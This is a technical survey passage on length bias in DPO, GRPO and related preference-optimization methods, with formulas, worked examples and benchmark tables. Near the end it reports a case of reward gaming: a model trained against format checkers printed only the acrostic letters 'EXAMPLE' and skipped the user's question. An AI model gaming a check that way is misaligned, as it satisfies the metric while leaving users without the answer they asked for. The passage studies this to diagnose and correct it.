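Some writers claim that standard DPO implicitly penalizes verbosity because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, notes that longer answers have lower total log-probabilities and infers that the loss can favour shorter ones when the chosen answer is much longer.

The argument would hold for a loss that compared raw log-probabilities, but DPO first subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same answer, which is also lower for long answers. If each token has a log-probability of −1.5 under both models, a 300-token answer totals −450 and a 200-token answer totals −300, but both have an implicit reward of zero.

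One of Roitman's examples shows the difference between log-probability and implicit reward. The chosen answer has a log-probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference model, while the rejected answer has −12.8 and −12.5. The chosen answer is less probable, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 its implicit reward is higher, at 0.08 compared with −0.03. Roitman's claim holds only when the log-ratios are negative for both answers, in which case the longer one does lose more reward.

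*SimPO* (2024) proposes a length-normalized loss without a reference model. An appendix acknowledges that the reference model in DPO already normalizes the reward for length implicitly, but adds that the policy might still exploit a length bias in the data.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a mathematical argument that DPO favours long answers. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find

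$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{DPO}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{DPO}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

A long answer usually has a much smaller probability than a short one, so the ratio is huge when the chosen answer is longer. Liu, Bai and colleagues infer that training then concentrates on raising the chosen answer's probability. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and converting the derivatives from answer probabilities to parameters multiplies each one by the answer's probability, which cancels the ratio exactly. The gradient formula above confirms this, since both bracketed sums have the same coefficient. Their result therefore does not establish that DPO favours long answers, although the method they built on it may still work.

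Lu and colleagues provide firmer evidence from experiments on two subsets of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Each subset had 27,000 pairs, and the chosen answer was always longer in one and always shorter in the other. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks after DPO on the subset with longer chosen answers, and 40.6% after DPO on the subset with shorter ones. Its score for following checkable instructions fell from 37.2% before DPO to 6.0% after training on the shorter answers.

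The two subsets contain different pairs, so they may differ in more than length. A comparison within the second subset avoids this problem. When Lu and colleagues changed the loss so that both answers in a pair contributed the same number of tokens, the average recovered to 49.7% and the instruction-following score to 33.9%, so the summing clearly mattered there. However, they do not report answer lengths for these runs, so the experiment shows harm from unequal lengths but does not show drift.

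DPO usually lengthens answers, but not always. In experiments by Liu, Bai and colleagues, it increased average answer length for all six models, by 8% to 41%. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, trained on pairs in which the chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones on average, by 24 to 91 tokens. DPO still lengthened answers in three of their four setups, by 2% to 14%, and shortened them by about 3% in the fourth. The average length difference between chosen and rejected answers evidently does not determine whether DPO lengthens or shortens a model's answers.

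### Answers outside the training data

Park and colleagues sampled 256 answers from each trained model and plotted their lengths beside those of the training answers. Many of the DPO models' answers were far longer than nearly all the training answers, so the models had learned from almost no comparisons between answers that long. Lower values of $\beta$, which restrain the policy less, led to longer answers.

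They then treated the implicit reward as an ordinary reward model and tested how well length predicted it. Length had little or no correlation with the reward on answers from the preference data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance on answers the policies had written themselves. This was true even of models trained with the length penalty described below.

Some of that 30% to 46% probably comes from how the measure is defined. When a policy generates an answer, the expected log-ratio at each step is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, which cannot be negative. The summed log-ratio therefore tends to grow with the number of tokens for any policy that has moved away from its reference model, so the regression does not prove that the policy has acquired a preference for length itself. The worked example is still realistic for the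 policy's own outputs, where a positive log-ratio across most of an answer is normal, though it is implausible on the training data.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that gives some further support. It ran beam search on a DPO policy, keeping several partial answers at each step and continuing with the most probable ones. On the Reddit summaries, answers became far longer once the search kept more than five partial answers, and the same happened with policies trained with PPO.

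DPO can shift probability towards answers absent from its training data because its loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in each pair. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contains one judgment preferring A to B and one preferring B to A, but none involving C. The loss is minimized whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B meets that condition, and so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C.

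They also trained a small network on a toy task with a single preference pair. The probability of both answers in the pair fell during training, and some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability. This result is not specific to long answers. But if training can shift probability to answers outside the data, a simple pattern such as "longer is slightly better" could determine which answers gain it.

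Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that weaker models depend more on that pattern. They repeated the regression on summaries from models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and length explained much more of the variance in implicit reward for the smallest model. Length also explained more when a higher $\beta$ kept the policy closer to its reference model. They hypothesize that a policy learns the simplest features first when it has little capacity or can't move far from its reference model. These results are consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that a lower $\beta$ gives longer answers, because the regression measures how much of the variance in reward length explains, not how long the answers are.

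The models in that study are small and old, and parameter count may not be the cause. Liu, Bai and colleagues had to correct for length more strongly in Llama 2 13B than in the newer and more capable Llama 3 8B. Earlier training may also matter. When Lu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, its average answer length went from 421 to 422 tokens. The average for a 13B model that had only been through SFT rose from 262 to 372 tokens on the same data.

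### Similarities to reinforcement learning

In both DPO and PPO, a slight preference for length in the data can cause a large change in the policy. Both also fail mainly on answers unlike those in the training pairs, where the learned reward, explicit in PPO and implicit in DPO, is least reliable.

PPO and DPO lengthen answers in different ways. In PPO, a longer answer can directly raise the training score, which is length exploitation in the strict sense. DPO computes its loss only from fixed pairs of answers, so writing longer answers cannot lower it. The loss can fall when the model learns to tell chosen from rejected answers by their length, and longer outputs are a side effect seen when the policy is sampled.

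A developer running PPO can see answers getting longer in the training logs and replace or recalibrate the reward model. With DPO, the developer has to stop and generate answers to see any growth, and can correct it only through the preference labels or the loss.

### Subtracting length from the reward

Park and colleagues derived a correction by starting from the objective that DPO is meant to solve and charging a price $\alpha$ for each token:

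$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The exact solution has the same form as before, with the penalized reward in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the original reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

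In the Bradley-Terry formula the $Z(x)$ terms cancel as usual, but the length terms remain. The result is the length-regularized loss, R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R\text{-}DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

A longer chosen answer gets a bonus inside the loss to account for the part of its win that is attributed to length. This leaves the policy less to learn from that pair than from one in which a short answer won in spite of its length.

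If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the two answers differ by 100 tokens, the length term is 1 or −1. When their implicit rewards are equal, the pair's gradient weight is 0.5 under ordinary DPO. Under R-DPO, it is 0.27 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each pair.

The strength of the penalty depends on $\alpha$ relative to $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution for these values would cut the odds of an answer by a factor of about 22,000 for every 100 extra tokens. Training stops well short of that, but the size of the factor shows why an $\alpha$ that looks small can shorten answers considerably.

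In Park and colleagues' 2024 experiments, R-DPO kept answers only slightly longer than the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty raised win rates slightly on dialogue and lowered them slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, similar win rates with much shorter answers are a reasonable result.

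The gains were larger when models were compared at matched length. Penalized models with a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models with $\beta$ at 0.5, but the penalized models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries. Penalizing length directly was therefore a better way to keep answers short than restraining the whole policy. These figures do not isolate the penalty's effect, because a $\beta$ of 0.5 limits every kind of change, not only growth in length.

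Park and colleagues also tracked one pair of runs through training. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, while answers grew little in the run with the length penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, however, still found over-optimization with the penalty in place.

Later work has mostly confirmed that R-DPO shortens answers, and has shown that it can shorten them too much. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that R-DPO made Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers 13% shorter, whereas ordinary DPO made them 2% longer. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 28.2%, about the same as DPO's 27.9%, but its raw win rate was 22.5%, compared with 27.5% for DPO and 22.6% for the starting model.

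*BA-DPO* (2026) reports a similar overshoot on a human-annotated dataset. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the policy then slightly preferred the shorter answer in the pairs used to test for bias. A fixed penalty per token applies whether or not the tokens are useful, and it continues to apply after the bias is gone.

Correcting the preference labels may work better than adding a length term to the loss when a suitable reward model is available. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), ordinary DPO trained on preferences from a length-debiased reward model achieved a higher win rate than R-DPO and controlled length better. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' results from relabelling pairs with calibrated scores.

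### Giving surplus tokens less weight

Two other methods from 2024 leave out the per-token price and change how much each token counts. Both use the length of the shorter answer in the pair, $m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$. With $q_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, the method of Liu, Bai and colleagues, LD-DPO, gives the longer answer the implicit reward

$$u^{LD}(x,y) = \beta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{m} q_t + \lambda \sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|} q_t\Big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

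The first $m$ tokens count in full, and any tokens beyond them count at a reduced weight $\lambda$. (Liu, Bai and colleagues call this weight $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in R-DPO.) At $\lambda = 1$ the method is ordinary DPO, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the extra tokens. In the example with 300 and 200 tokens, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the margin from 0.2 to 0.1.

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, draws $m$ tokens at random from the longer answer and ignores the rest:

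$$u^{Sam}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t \in S} q_t, \qquad S \text{ a random set of } m \text{ token positions}$$

The shorter answer keeps all its tokens. In the example, each answer contributes 200 terms of 0.02, so the margin is zero. The policy still processes the whole answer when it computes the log-ratios, and tokens are left out only of the sum.

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. A GPT-4 model judges each answer against one from an earlier GPT-4 version. The table gives the mean answer length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate.

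| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT only | 220, 6.6% | 266, 6.7% | 198, 7.6% | 259, 8.8% | 208, 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452, 23.5% | 487, 25.5% | 461, 26.3% | 484, 26.1% | 449, 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 167, 8.4% | 235, 12.6% | 155, 12.2% | 200, 14.6% | 144, 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326, 38.3% | 393, 40.2% | 318, 41.1% | 368, 40.8% | 308, 44.0% |
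| Qwen2 7B, SFT only | 173, 7.6% | 204, 10.2% | 168, 8.8% | 187, 10.9% | 155, 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373, 34.1% | 437, 35.6% | 365, 38.9% | 399, 37.1% | 356, 40.9% |

LD-DPO has the highest win rate in every row. It also makes all six models' answers shorter than they were before preference training.

The comparison favours LD-DPO in one respect, because Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of its $\lambda$ but used a single $\alpha$ of 0.05 for R-DPO on every model. SamPO has no such setting to tune. Length-controlled win rates also still depend partly on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which instructing one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its rate between 23% and 29%. Gaps of two to four points between methods whose answers differ in length therefore call for some caution.

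The best $\lambda$ was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 achieved most of the reduction in length, and lowering it further made the answers worse. Since discarding the surplus tokens entirely reduced quality, they must carry some information about it.

Another test on the same model reduced the weight of the surplus in only one answer of each pair. Average length fell from 393 tokens to 352 when that was the chosen answer, and to 351 when it was the rejected one. Reducing the weight in both lowered the average to 308. Long rejected answers therefore contribute to the drift about as much as long chosen ones.

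SamPO's effect on length is less consistent. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on the Anthropic dialogue data, where SamPO cut the average answer from 250 tokens under DPO to 113 and raised the win rate over the SFT model from 74% to 83%. On Reddit summaries, the win rate also rose, from 61% to 66%, but the average length increased from 54 tokens to 70. *BA-DPO* also found longer answers under SamPO than under DPO at both model sizes it tested. Comparing equal numbers of tokens removes the arithmetic advantage of a longer answer, but the policy can still learn to favour content that usually appears in longer answers.

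The random sampling itself does not seem to matter much. Li and colleagues tried a simpler version that keeps every token of the longer answer but scales its sum down by the ratio of the two lengths. On Llama 3 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 52.6%, compared with 52.2% for SamPO and 48.1% for DPO. Average answer lengths under the two corrections differed by less than 1%.

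LD-DPO's lead was smaller in those 2025 experiments. In the same setup, it reached 52.1%, level with SamPO, and its answers were 6% shorter than DPO's. On a different dataset, it scored 28.6% against DPO's 27.9%, with slightly longer answers.

Human evaluation doesn't settle the ranking of these methods. In Li and colleagues' study, two experts each judged answers to 50 questions. They preferred DPO's answers to the starting model's in 46% and 50% of cases, SamPO's in 48% and 46%, and LD-DPO's in 56% and 48%. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

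Lu and colleagues ran a larger evaluation on a 72-billion-parameter model, with 30 annotators and 500 to 1,000 difficult items in each of three areas. Annotators marked 78.2% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72.0% for DPO and 70.0% for the SFT model. This is good evidence that SamPO can improve answers, but Lu and colleagues don't report answer lengths for this evaluation.

### When the policy writes its own pairs

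Many developers run DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. This restores the feedback loop that ordinary DPO lacks, because the length of the answers in each round's pairs depends on the policy trained in the previous round.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of direct preference optimization on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew from an average of 1,376 characters at the start to about 5,600 after the third round. The long answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning.

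Their remedy adds the R-DPO length term to each round. In round $i$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_i$ is both the policy at the start of the round and the reference model. Because the reference is updated every round, the KL term limits how far the policy can move within a round but not over several rounds. Small increases in length can therefore accumulate unless something else limits them.

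Liu, Zhou and colleagues applied no penalty in the first round, because they wanted answers to grow to about 2,000 characters, the typical length for leading models on the benchmark. From the second round, they set $\alpha$ to 0.02. Average length was 2,058 characters after the first round, 1,938 after the second and 2,045 after the third.

| After three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean characters |
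|---|---|---|---|
| Without length penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |
| With length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

Without the penalty, the raw win rate was higher but the length-controlled win rate was lower, as expected if the judge rewarded length. The penalized model also scored higher on two other chat benchmarks, with 7.02 against 6.41 on MT-Bench and 20.7% against 18.1% on Arena-Hard. However, a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard, slightly better than both models.

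The penalized model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 72.0% before training to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The drop began in the round that introduced the penalty, so the penalty may have made the model less likely to work through the steps. Further training on chat preferences could equally be the cause, since Liu, Zhou and colleagues give no maths scores for the unpenalized model. They also note that their penalty measures length, not verbosity, and suggest replacing the token count with a reward model trained to recognise wordiness.

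## How token averaging and automatic checks can shorten answers

Dividing an answer's summed log-probability or log-ratio by its number of tokens keeps the answer from gaining or losing score just because it has more tokens. It also gives each token in a shorter answer more weight in training. Other things being equal, every token in a 100-token answer, including the end-of-sequence token, gets three times the weight of a token in a 300-token answer. Training therefore raises the probability of stopping more after a good short answer than after a good long one, and lowers it more after a bad short answer than after a bad long one. As a result, averaging can push length in either direction.

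### Length normalization in preference losses

SimPO, the 2024 loss that works without a reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

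The constant $\gamma$ is a margin. When the chosen answer leads by exactly $\gamma$, the loss is still $\log 2$, so training continues to widen the lead.

If a loss used raw totals without subtracting a reference model's, almost all of the gradient would come from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, because totals are higher for short answers. In the earlier example, the 300-token and 200-token answers had totals of −450 and −300, at −1.5 per token. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin is −15 even with $\beta$ at 0.1, and the pair gets a gradient weight of almost 1. If the shorter answer is chosen, the margin is +15 and the weight is less than one in a million. With averages, both answers score −1.5 per token, so the difference in length gives neither an advantage.

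Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio:

$$u^{LN}_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The rest of the DPO loss is unchanged. A uniform log-ratio of 0.02 per token now gives both answers the same reward, whatever their lengths. Averages are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger.

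Developers still use this loss in 2026. *Limite 1B*, a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics, received one epoch of length-normalized DPO with $\beta$ set to 5. In each preference pair, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one.

Answers still became longer, by 19% to 59% across seven maths benchmarks. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American competition, the mean length rose from 27,725 tokens to 35,506. Much of the added length appears to have been useful, since accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by 4 to 9 points, when answers could run to about 127,000 tokens. Under a limit of 61,440 tokens, accuracy fell on four of them, presumably because more answers reached the limit before finishing. Length normalization removes one arithmetic cause of growth, but the policy can still learn from the pairs to reason at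 greater length.

### Whether averaging favours shorter rejected answers

Gupta and colleagues argue that averaging creates its own shortcut. Text often becomes easier to predict as it goes on, because earlier sentences narrow down what can follow, so long answers tend to have a higher average log-probability per token than short ones. Training is meant to lower that average for rejected answers, and a shorter rejected answer would already have a lower average.

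Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both have 300 tokens and an average log-probability of −1.2 per token. With $\beta$ at 2 and no target margin, the loss is 0.693. If the rejected answer had ended after 100 tokens, when its average was still −1.5, the difference between the averages, multiplied by $\beta$, would be 0.6. The loss would then be 0.437, even though the policy had learned nothing about why the answer was worse.

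Only the first step of this argument is based on measurements. Gupta and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability per token fell as answers got longer on UltraFeedback, for two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then conjecture that adding tokens lowers this average for at least some coherent answers, which they call the "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion" (URSLA). They acknowledge that it may not hold for incoherent text or unfamiliar subjects.

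The conclusion about training follows from the chain rule. With $\bar{\ell}(y)$ for the average negative log-probability of a rejected answer,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial |y|} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar{\ell}(y)} \cdot \frac{\partial \bar{\ell}(y)}{\partial |y|} > 0$$

The first factor is negative because the loss falls as the rejected answer becomes less probable. The second is negative by the conjecture. Their product is positive, so the loss falls as the rejected answer gets shorter.

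This derivation has two gaps. It applies the conjecture to every rejected answer, although the conjecture covers only some answers. More seriously, it treats length as something gradient descent can change, but a 300-token rejected answer in a fixed dataset stays 300 tokens long throughout training. Training can only change the probabilities of those tokens, and lowering the probability of the whole answer tends to lower the probability of its end token too, which would discourage stopping there. Some of the probability taken from the other tokens could go to stopping earlier, but the derivation doesn't show that it does. The shortcut is more plausible when the policy writes new pairs every round, because its own shorter answers can then enter the training data.

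The plot is also limited because it compares different answers of different lengths, rather than shorter and longer versions of the same answer. Long answers may be more predictable because they contain more lists and stock phrases.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. Gupta and colleagues describe SimPO's answers as terse compared with those from their own method, but the win rates they list for Mistral-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 suggest otherwise. SimPO's raw win rate is 34.8% and its length-controlled rate is 32.1%. A raw rate above the length-controlled rate usually means the answers were longer than the opponent's. DPO's rates on the same model are 24.9% raw and 26.8% length-controlled. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's raw rate of 40.5% is below its length-controlled rate of 44.7%, so the direction seems to depend on the model.

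### Acting on the end-of-sequence token

REFA's remedy is a penalty on the probability of stopping. For each prompt, Gupta and colleagues take all the preferred and rejected answers and add this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{R}_{target} = \kappa \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid x, y)\,\max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid x, y)$ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the point where answer $y$ stops, $L$ is the length of the longest answer to that prompt, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. For answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the multipliers are 200, 100 and 0. Training therefore lowers the stopping probability most at the end of the shortest answer.

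On Mistral-7B, average answer length increased with $\kappa$, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best balance between length and win rate. This is good evidence that the end token is an effective way to control length, but weak evidence for the shortcut, because a penalty on stopping would lengthen answers whether or not the shortcut existed.

The full REFA method reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.6% on a Llama-3-8B base model, compared with 22.0% for SimPO. REFA also compares whole sets of answers, while SimPO compares pairs, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the regularizer.

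The same token can serve to shorten answers. A second version of the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{indep} = -\kappa \sum_{y} \log \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid x, y)$$

Minimizing it makes the policy more likely to stop where the training answers stopped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average length fell as $\kappa$ rose, and the length-controlled win rate peaked at a $\kappa$ of about 0.1.

A third version aims for a token budget $b$. With $p_t$ for the probability of ending at position $t$, it is

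$$\mathcal{R}_{budget} = \kappa\Big(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{b-1} p_t - \frac{1}{|y|-b}\sum_{t=b+1}^{|y|} p_t\Big)$$

The first sum penalizes stopping before the budget and the second rewards stopping after it. Gupta and colleagues tested budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens. Average length generally moved towards the budget as $\kappa$ increased, but strict enforcement lowered the length-controlled win rate. Using one budget for every prompt lengthens answers to simple questions and cuts short the answers to difficult ones. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can produce a distribution of lengths with two peaks.

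### Division by length in GRPO

GRPO as DeepSeek introduced it averages over tokens too. Leaving out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits each update, its objective for a group of $G$ answers is

$$\mathcal{J}_{GRPO} = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{G\,|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability when the answer was generated, and it starts at 1. All tokens in an answer share the answer's advantage $\hat{A}_i$, so each has a weight of $\hat{A}_i/(G|y_i|)$.

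Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem. Two are correct, at 100 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, at the same lengths. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are +1 and −1. The last column shows the weights if the objective instead divides the sum over all tokens by the group's total of 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with one average over the group |
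|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.0010 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0006 | +0.0010 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0010 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0006 | −0.0010 |

When one answer is four times as long as another, GRPO reinforces each token of the shorter answer four times as strongly if both are correct, and penalises each token of the longer answer only a quarter as much if both are wrong. Training therefore favours shorter answers among the correct ones and longer answers among the wrong ones.

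The average length may therefore hardly change. In the example, training encourages short answers as much as it discourages them, and the same is true of long answers. If correctness is unrelated to length, these effects roughly cancel across many groups. Correct answers could become shorter and wrong ones longer while the mean stays the same, so it makes sense to report the two lengths separately.

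### Token-level averages and learned weights

Two variants from 2025 remove the unequal weights. Dr. GRPO drops the divisions by answer length and by the group's standard deviation. The standard policy gradient, which *Limite 1B* derives in an appendix, does not divide by answer length either. DAPO takes a single average over all tokens, as shown in the last column.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, put all three methods into one formula:

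$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G} f_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

If $\mu$ is the group's mean answer length, the answer weight $f_i$ is $\mu/|y_i|$ in GRPO, 1 in DAPO and $\mu$ in Dr. GRPO, leaving aside Dr. GRPO's change to the advantage. In the example, $\mu$ is 250, so GRPO gives the short answers a weight of 2.5 and the long ones 0.625. Dr. GRPO and DAPO differ only by a constant factor within a group, but across prompts Dr. GRPO gives more weight to prompts with longer answers.

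Weighting every token equally gives longer answers more total weight. Under the single average, each 400-token answer has a total weight of 0.4 and each 100-token answer has 0.1. Under GRPO, every answer has 0.25. *Limite 1B* describes both choices as biased by length and states a preference for the token-level bias.

That model went through three reinforcement learning runs. Its mean answer length fell by 35% to 48% across the seven benchmarks in the first run and by a further 6% to 16% in the second, then rose by 34% to 46% in the third. The third run started from a different checkpoint, used a learned model to assign credit to individual tokens, and allowed answers about twice as long. All three runs used token-level averaging, so the averaging rule evidently did not determine whether answers became shorter or longer.

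The shortening in the first run also did fairly little harm to accuracy. With ample room for long answers, accuracy changed by −2.7 to +1.4 points, depending on the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues proposed letting training choose the weights. They measure how far each answer's length is from the group's mean, in units of the standard deviation $s$, and then apply an exponent $\lambda$:

$$h_i = 1 + r\,\frac{|y_i| - \mu}{s}, \qquad f_i = G \cdot \frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_j e^{h_j^{\lambda}}}$$

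The constant $r$, which was 1/9 in the experiments, limits the effect of length. A positive $\lambda$ gives longer answers more weight, and a negative one gives them less. $\lambda$ starts at zero, where all answers have a weight of 1, as in DAPO.

These adjustments are small. In the group of four, a $\lambda$ of 1 would give weights of about 0.89 and 1.11, whereas GRPO's weights differ by a factor of four.

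Because $\lambda$ follows the gradient of the training objective, it tends to rise when the longer answers in a group have positive advantages and to fall when the shorter ones do. This seems reasonable when the reward is a check on correctness, as it mainly was here. If a reward model scores longer answers higher regardless of quality, these updates could reinforce the drift towards longer answers.

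Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 maths problems for 160 steps. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Token-level average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.9% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 42.8% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 51.9% | 53.5% |

Learned weights scored 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO. Answer lengths differed little. On the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers settled at 680 to 700 tokens and the other two methods' answers at 660 to 690. Replacing GRPO's division with a token-level average changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

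The runs were short and no answer could exceed 2,048 tokens, so lengths had little room to diverge. The effect could be larger in long reasoning runs, where one answer in a group can be many times the length of another. Still, the result suggests that a developer who sees strong drift in an ordinary maths run should also look for other causes.

The choice of training answers can also affect length bias. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept GRPO's division by length but added a small output layer to make the training answers more varied, then removed it after training. They report less length bias than with ordinary GRPO and higher accuracy on most of their maths and coding benchmarks.

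Updating the policy as soon as enough groups have finished speeds up training, but it can favor short answers because long ones take longer to generate. *Limite 1B* identifies this as a possible cause of shorter reasoning and of too much training on easy problems. Its developers therefore waited for complete batches of groups, but they did not measure how large the effect would have been.

### Checks that an almost empty answer can pass

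Answers shorten much more abruptly when the reward depends only on their form. Tsymboi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to follow explicit instructions in Russian, such as rules about formatting, wording and length. Small programs checked whether each answer obeyed its instruction. During training, the average reward rose while the average length fell sharply.

In one case, a user asked how many people in a random sample of 250 Americans would be expected to have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model had to write its entire answer as an acrostic, with the first letters of the lines spelling "EXAMPLE". It printed only the seven letters, one per line. An acrostic checker could accept this, but the user did not get the answer, 50.

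Such a check does not reward additional text, which may break the rule. If each line had a 99% chance of complying, a 7-line answer would pass 93% of the time and a 40-line answer 67% of the time. The shorter answers would then have higher advantages on average, so GRPO would make them more common even without division by length.

Answer length seems to depend more on the reward than on the algorithm. When the same team used GRPO to train a chat model against a reward model that gave verbose answers higher scores, answers became longer. When they used DPO on the instruction-following data, answers grew to about 1.5 times their previous length and compliance did not improve.

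In a third case from the same project, Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model to call external software tools. When the correct response was ordinary text, any text without a tool call earned the full reward. An empty reply would have passed, but this gap in the check did not make replies collapse in length. The researchers attribute this to the reward being the same for all such replies, which gave short ones no advantage over long ones.

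### Adding a check on quality

For the instruction-following model, Tsymboi and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, explicit length penalties, a penalty from a model acting as judge, and several corrections based on a reward model. The version they adopted combines the result of the formal check, $V_i$, with a reward model's score, $S_i$:

$$R_i = V_i + q_i, \qquad q_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{answer passes, } S_i > \tau_i \\ -0.5 & \text{answer passes, } S_i \le \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{answer fails} \end{cases}$$

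An answer passes when $V_i$ is above zero. Each prompt has its own threshold $\tau_i$, which is the average reward model score of eight answers to that prompt from a larger model with 235 billion parameters. Thresholds based on a reference answer or on the SFT model's own answers worked less well.

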